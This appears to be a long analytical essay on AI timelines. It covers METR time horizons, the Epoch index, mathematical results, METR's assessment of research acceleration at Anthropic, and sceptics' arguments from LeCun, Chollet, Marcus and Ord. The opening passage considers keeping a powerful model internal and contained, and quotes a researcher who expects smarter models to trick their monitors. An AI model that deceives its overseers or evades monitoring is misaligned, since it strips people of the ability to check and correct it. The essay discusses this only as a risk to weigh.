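The best argument for the proposal is that a company can watch a few thousand employees far more closely than millions of customers. Criminals would find it harder to get access, and the company could withdraw the model immediately if it misbehaved. Internal use can also reveal faults before customers encounter them, as it did with OpenAI's model for long tasks. This is a good argument for using a model internally before release, as long as the company first has strong evidence that it can contain the model, but a weaker one for keeping it inside forever.

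Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the summer's incidents support this. Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. IBTimes UK quotes a researcher who expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." If that is right, such models could trick employees as well as customers. Customers and independent researchers sometimes find faults that a developer missed, but they couldn't examine a model that stayed permanently internal. The company might also rely on that model more and more to build its successors.

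Releasing the model would still be more dangerous than keeping it inside the company, because the dangers of internal use would remain and outsiders could misuse it too. Some employees want to stop training new models altogether, which would avoid the risks of building more dangerous ones, at least at their own company. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match its models' hacking abilities soon. If so, keeping such a model inside will only delay outsiders' access to these abilities, and how much good that does depends on whether defenders can use the delay to repair their systems.

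## The case that human-level AI is a few years away

LeCun's other reply is that human-level AI is too far off to worry about yet. People who expect it within a few years mostly give two arguments. One is that AI has been improving quickly and fairly steadily, and if this continues, it will soon be able to finish projects that take a skilled person months. The other is that AI now helps build better AI, which could speed up progress further.

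### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this trend, the time horizon. Ordinary tests are poor at tracking progress over many years because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder tests that follow aren't comparable with the old ones. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks and ranking every task by how long it takes a skilled person. The easiest are 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

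A model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task in human working time, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = h. The number k describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time at tasks that take a person about seven minutes, and 99% of the time only at tasks that take about seven seconds. The far end of the curve is uncertain, but a model with a long 50% horizon can clearly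 still fail often at short tasks.

The figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
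| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | About 16 hours |

The horizon grew 240-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

### What happens if the trend continues

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times the 16 hours that Mythos Preview reached in March 2026. AI is therefore about seven doublings (a factor of 128) from a 50% chance of finishing a year-long project.

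How soon that happens depends on the doubling time, and estimates differ because they cover different periods. METR's original study estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and found a doubling time of 89 days (about three months) since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 129 days (slightly over four months) since 2023.

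The table also shows dates for 80% success. These are calculated from a starting point of 4 hours, the figure for Mythos Preview in a chart of METR's data in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That leaves about nine doublings.

| Time per doubling | Year-long project at 50% success | Year-long project at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | March 2029 |
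| 7 months | April 2030 | June 2031 |

An error in the starting point also matters, though less than an error in the doubling time. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, which spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to find that model's limit, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones.

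This problem has grown. METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026, and said it needed longer ones. Metavert's summary of the data in October gave no horizons for the newest models. The extrapolation therefore starts from a measurement at the limit of what the test can detect, and assumes that the trend has continued since.

It also assumes that success on tests carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to grade. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other people and other tasks, that goals change mid-project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. A year-long project would involve far more of this than a ten-minute one, so the gap between tests and work might widen as the horizon grows.

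Reliability is another difficulty. A manager would rarely give a year's work to someone with a 50% chance of failing, especially if checking the result took weeks. The 80% column only partly accounts for this, since many jobs need success rates well above 80%. But AI can attempt the same project many times, so a low success rate matters less when failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the extrapolation only predicts when AI will be able to do long software projects, not when it will reach HLMI, the AI Impacts survey's term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Second Thoughts makes a similar point about METR's original study, which it says many people wrongly took as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

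### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, measures progress by combining results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

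Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which agrees well with METR's recent data. This support is only partly independent, because the rule is based on models that METR has tested, and both measures rely mainly on tasks with clear answers. If AI were improving much faster at tests than at ordinary work, both measures would probably overstate its progress.

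### The mathematical results of 2026

Some of the fastest progress has been in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. He had thought the gap between solving such problems and having new mathematical ideas might be larger.

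In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Todd wrote in late October that nobody had formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. Leading AI companies' reputation for mathematics has also suffered. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) mentions an apparent breakthrough that led to accusations of stealing mathematicians' work.

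OpenAI published another 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a written one, although people still have to check that it proves the statement they care about. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* is rightly cautious in saying only that Claude "reportedly" helped with the Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

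If even a modest share of these proofs is correct, it will be hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. The proofs are weaker evidence about how AI would do in ordinary jobs. A mathematician can state a problem in a paragraph, a computer can often check the solution, and repeated failures harm nobody, but few tasks in a hospital or a courtroom have these advantages.

### How AI could speed up its own development

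A better model can help researchers finish the next model sooner, and that model can help them even more. Whether this feedback loop grows or fades depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to find.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to make one improvement to its AI, which then makes its research 1.5 times as fast. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next improvement takes 1.2 times as much work and arrives in 9.6 months (12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5). If this pattern continues, the one after that will take 7.7 months. But if each improvement takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the waits grow from 12 months to 14.4 and then 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI makes research faster every time.

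The parts of research that AI can't speed up also limit the loop. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October 2026 said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Suppose AI does 55% of a company's research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The company would then work about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0). Even if that 55% took no time, the company would work only 2.2 times as fast as before. The remaining 45% might be meetings, decisions about what to try, or waiting for experiments that need scarce chips.

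In the extreme form of the loop, which researchers sometimes call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor without human help. The case for short timelines doesn't require this. If AI doubled the pace of progress and kept it there, four years of expected progress would take two.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

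Outsiders have had reason to be wary of Anthropic's claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

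In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Readers of the public version could easily have thought the speed-up was much smaller.

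METR then studied the question with far more access. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined benchmark scores for the company's unreleased models. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

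Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's work. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's extra help. METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

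A doubled pace would bring the extrapolated dates much closer. If the time horizon had doubled every two months since March 2026, instead of every four, AI would reach year-long projects at 50% success in May 2027. This assumes Anthropic's progress on its own index carries over fully to time horizons, which nobody has shown.

METR's estimate also depends on the analysis and which models it includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. The opposite explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

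The cause of the acceleration is disputed too. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right if Anthropic had greatly increased something other than training compute, such as staff or the computing power for experiments. AI would then explain less of the acceleration.

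Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a sensible safety reason, but a company protecting a commercial secret would say the same, and McCandlish openly gave both reasons.

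Still, the new assessment changed some informed people's minds. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. The acceleration is clearest when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models, so people who see only public products would tend to notice it late.

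### Evidence that research is speeding up less

Naam, a technology writer, argues that the famous charts exaggerate both what AI can do and how quickly it is improving. He cites data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

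This is far below the 4 hours on METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knew the problem might be up to ten times as fast. But Naam calculates that time horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so he thinks the messiness of real work explains much of the rest.

A large gap between test results and real work need not mean a long delay. If AI's performance on real work lagged behind its test results by a factor of 33 but improved at the same rate, it would be about five doublings behind, or 20 months if each doubling took four months. Starting from 16-minute tasks in October 2026, AI would reach 80% success on year-long projects in early 2031 if task length doubled every four months, and in spring 2034 if it doubled every seven. These dates are later than those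 in the table above but still within ten years.

Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's scenario would predict. If that continues, the extrapolation from METR's tests will be badly wrong. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

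METR has run a more controlled test of AI research using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

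METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. An AI's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the AI and a person give equal value. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the models were worth using for cheap improvements but not for expensive ones.

This result is striking because the speedrun is a well-defined task with a clear score, which ought to suit AI. But it is only one task, people had already found most of the easy gains on it, and METR did not test the stronger models that Anthropic was using internally by the autumn. The result shows that the earlier models were poor at one kind of independent research. It doesn't conflict with METR's findings at Anthropic, which are mostly about AI assisting human researchers.

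### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project combines the time-horizon trend and the feedback loop in one model to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If new algorithms let a company get the same results from half as many chips, its effective compute doubles without any new hardware. The AI Futures Project explains that the original version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The forecast depends on how fast companies add chips and improve their algorithms, and on how much AI helps them do so.

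In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland brought his own forward by a similar amount. A later update in 2026 improved the model and its evidence, and made their timelines slightly shorter again. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median is close to the July 2028 date in the simple extrapolation, but both rely on METR's data, so the extrapolation doesn't independently confirm his forecast.

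The project is better known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI quickly takes over AI research. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, but that any particular detail might be unlikely. They included the details because they thought specific hypotheses were useful, though readers often treat the scenario as a precise prediction.

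Thezvi thinks METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario, while Todd cites the project's estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Both could be right if research is ahead of the scenario and other parts are behind.

An automated coder would still be some way from human-level AI. People who expect the gap to close quickly again rely on the feedback loop, since an AI that takes over coding could speed up the remaining research. The gap will close quickly this way only if coding is a large enough part of that research, or if AI soon becomes good at the other parts.

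### The dates that company leaders give

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away (2030 to 2035). By May 2026 he was saying around 2030, possibly sooner.

He sets a demanding threshold, usually a system with all the mental abilities that people have. He thinks today's systems still lack several of them. They don't automatically learn from new experiences, they lose track of details in long tasks, and they make basic mistakes in reasoning. His forecast therefore assumes that researchers will solve these problems in two or three years, and the trend in time horizons doesn't guarantee that they will.

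Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. This is his preferred term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work by itself for days or weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be a few thousand days away, which would be late 2032 if he meant three thousand. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance AI.

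When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work".

Astra doesn't seem to meet that definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. It did much better on ARC-AGI-3, which has models play unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard setup, which allows fair comparisons between models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that even the higher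 score wasn't proof of AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

All these leaders have something to gain from predicting short timelines. A company that seems close to AGI can more easily raise money and hire talented people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. The Associated Press reports that experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were also trying to win public favor and influence how governments oversee them. Hassabis acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

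These motives are a reason to give the leaders' dates less weight, but they don't show the dates are wrong. Company leaders also see unreleased models, and Todd found that over the previous 18 months they had been only slightly too optimistic. Companies don't always exaggerate in public, either. Anthropic's public statement in August made AI's effect on its research sound smaller than its private estimate did. METR has less to gain than the companies it studies. It takes no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave it free use of its models for the assessment.

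## The case that human-level AI is further off

People have four quite different reasons for expecting human-level AI later than the company leaders do. Some think today's methods lack something essential. Some think the methods work, but that developers will run short of the chips, power, data or money needed to extend them. Others think test scores exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job. Still others think even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. Evidence against one of these views may not weaken the others. For example, GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is relevant to whether language models can handle new situations, but not to how quickly hospitals will buy AI.

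### LeCun's argument for world models

LeCun argues in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that language models will never reach human-level intelligence by themselves. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. This works because there are few enough words for the model to give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for the next frame of a video, because there are far too many possible frames. A model trained to predict every pixel also wastes resources on details that can't be predicted from the earlier frames.

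Scientists avoid this problem by leaving out what they can't predict. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. LeCun wants AI to find simplifications like this for itself. In his design, called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), one part turns what the system sees into a simplified description, and another part predicts how that description will change. Training can go wrong if the first part produces the same description whatever the system sees, which makes the prediction trivial.

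A system that can predict the results of actions it hasn't taken has what LeCun calls a world model. It can plan by searching for a series of actions that leads to a chosen result. He says a pure language model does no such search and produces one word after another, with the same amount of computation for each, however hard the question is.

LeCun also compares how much data children and language models learn from. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reports his figures that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to 115 terabytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. The comparison is not very strong evidence, because most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind grow up intelligent with far less data. This objection doesn't refute LeCun's wider claim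 that intelligence needs a rich source of information about some underlying reality, since blind children still touch, hear and move.

Reasoning models partly answer LeCun's point about computation, because they spend more computation on hard questions. He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. According to Digital Watch, he said in 2025 that people wouldn't be able to call whatever reached human level a language model anymore. This makes his prediction hard to disprove, because any system that succeeded would have something added and so wouldn't count as a language model. A more useful question is whether systems developed from language models can do what he said language models couldn't.

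Many researchers shared his doubts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling rather than dates, so someone could give that answer and still expect AGI within ten years because they expected researchers to find the missing ideas. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

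In July 2025 Yann LeCun said that AI might match or surpass people in nearly every domain "possibly within the next decade". He added that he couldn't imagine even being on a good path in less than five years, and that it would probably take longer. Digital Watch summarized this as human-level AI "within 5-10 years", which is more definite than what he said. He repeated the five-year estimate in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*. In September he said that AI more intelligent than people would probably come eventually, but not in the next three years, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports.

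These statements are compatible with human-level AI arriving in the early 2030s, which is soon enough to matter if safety research takes a decade. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. Alliancy points out that if language models are too limited to be dangerous, people should worry instead about the systems LeCun hopes to build.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning something new

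François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize, had a more testable objection, which was that he thought language models did well at problems like those in their training data and badly at new ones. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that he said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years by drawing money away from other approaches. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so its tests use puzzles that ordinary people solve without special knowledge.

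When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people had solved all 135 of its game environments without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1%. On each level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. The person is the second-best of ten first-time players. If the AI takes 100 moves where the person took 10, it gets 1%, not 10%. Using fewer moves than the person earns no extra credit.

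| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Squaring makes the rise look steeper than it was. A model that solved every level would score 7.8% if it took 3.6 times as many moves as the person, and 62.7% if it took about 1.3 times as many. This is only a rough guide, because real models also fail some levels outright. The change was still very fast. After GPT-5.6 Sol's result, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the line on the chart, if extended, would reach the test's maximum score by the end of the year.

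Astra's higher score, 99.9%, came from a special setup, which is good reason for caution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built it a custom strategy, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's setup helped it reuse its earlier work but gave it no strategy for any particular game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and planned with it. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

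Astra explored an unfamiliar world, worked out how it behaved and used that knowledge to plan, which is close to what LeCun and Chollet thought language models couldn't do. LeCun could reply that the games are far simpler than a kitchen, and that a model that writes its rules in symbols still hasn't learned physics from video. Those are fair points about robots, but they are a weaker defense of the general claim that such systems can't plan.

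At the launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He deserves credit for revising his forecast when he could have explained the result away.

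Chollet's colleagues at ARC Prize still don't call Astra AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes co-founder Mike Knoop: "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's tests are meant to find what people can still do more easily than AI, so it replaces each test once AI passes it. Critics can complain about this, and GPT-5.6 had already scored above 90% on both earlier versions. If ARC Prize ever can't design a test that people pass and AI fails, that will be strong evidence that Chollet's objection no longer applies.

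### New mathematics

Sceptics have also said that language models only retrieve answers. LeCun said in an interview that they have enormous memories but don't come up with new solutions, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*.

Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, was meant to stay difficult for years. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain a rise of this size.

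Tier 4 problems have known answers, some of which could have leaked into the training data. A leak is less plausible for open problems. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems in a new FrontierMath set drawn from questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that a computer verified both proofs. No other model solved any. The attempts cost up to $300 each, and the testers spent more than $220,000 on additional runs that did not count toward the official score.

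Astra did more than retrieve existing answers, unless somebody had already solved those two problems and nobody noticed, but it failed on the other 66. AI can now produce some new mathematics at considerable expense. This contradicts LeCun's statement, but it doesn't show that AI can choose a fruitful research question or recognize an important result.

### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written the day OpenAI launched Astra, he called it a genuine advance and said he felt vindicated by its symbolic notes. He now thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

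Marcus's claim of vindication is only half right. Astra does use symbols, as he said a capable system would, but OpenAI seems to have achieved this by training a language model further, an approach he had doubted for years. OpenAI hasn't explained how Astra works, so outsiders can't tell how much of the design is new.

His point about reliability is much stronger. Pixel Magazine reports that the hallucination rate on one test of factual knowledge fell from 92% to 51%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Even the lower rate would be too high for an employee to keep a job for long. The next public version was little better. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

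At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten. The results of 2026 come close on games and proofs, but a Pulitzer-quality book still looks far off. Brundage could lose the bet even if AI were better than people at most office work.

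### Shortages of chips, power, data and money

Even if present methods would eventually reach human-level AI, progress could slow before they do. Developers usually have to multiply their computing power to get each further improvement, so steady progress requires exponentially growing spending. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $190 billion in 2033 and more than $1 trillion in 2035. Investors will stop funding this growth long before then unless AI is already earning enormous sums.

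The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He thinks companies are getting less from making models larger, so they have turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models think for longer. By his reading of OpenAI's published charts, it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from thinking 100 times as long.

Companies could afford to greatly increase reinforcement learning at first because it was a small part of the cost of training. If it is 1% of that cost, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. Once it is half the cost, the same increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. Having models think longer also adds expense, because the company has to pay for the extra computation every time someone uses the model.

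Developers may also run short of training text. Xataka cites Epoch AI's estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good public text, and that developers could exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun says a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens. If training sets tripled every year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion in about two years.

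So far these limits have not stopped progress. Reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, requires no new human text. This may be one reason for the rapid gains in those fields, but the method is less useful for work that is hard to grade. Todd argued in March 2025 that larger models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. In October 2026 he wrote that they had done so up to then.

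Longer thinking can save money. ARC Prize reports that Astra's run on the standard setup cost about $48,000 at medium effort but $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. This is one test, so it doesn't refute Ord's general argument. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that there would be enough power and chips by 2030 for a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

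Ord's forecast covers 2027 onward, so results from 2026 can't disprove it. Much depends on whether AI gets good enough at research before the shortages arrive, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be able to replace an AI company's human researchers in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their forecasts because of METR's study of Anthropic, so the change is only as reliable as that study.

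How long a shortage would delay human-level AI depends heavily on how much more computing power that AI needs. Suppose effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows tenfold every two years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and tenfold every eight years after that.

| Further growth needed for human-level AI | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown after 2030 |
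|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2030 | 2030 |
| 1,000-fold | 2032 | 2038 |
| 10,000-fold | 2034 | 2046 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. If inputs run short around 2030, human-level AI is likely to come either before then or much later. Someone who expects the shortages should therefore put relatively little probability on the years just after they begin, but can't use the shortages to rule out human-level AI in the next few years.

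### Karpathy's decade, and the gap between tests and jobs

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He uses language models heavily, but he thought the agents of the time lacked too many of the abilities of a good employee, and that each would take years to develop.

He had learned at Tesla how long a product can take after an impressive demonstration. Going from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Long jobs need the higher reliability. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of jobs. At 99.9%, the worker finishes 90%. An AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do better, so some of the progress may come from error correction instead of fewer errors.

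Karpathy also emphasized continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new accountant gradually learns which clients pay late and which of the boss's instructions to take literally. A language model normally starts each project with the same trained weights and has only the information about earlier projects that someone gives it. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra invented useful notation for each ARC-AGI-3 game but discarded it afterward, so it did not build up knowledge from one task to the next.

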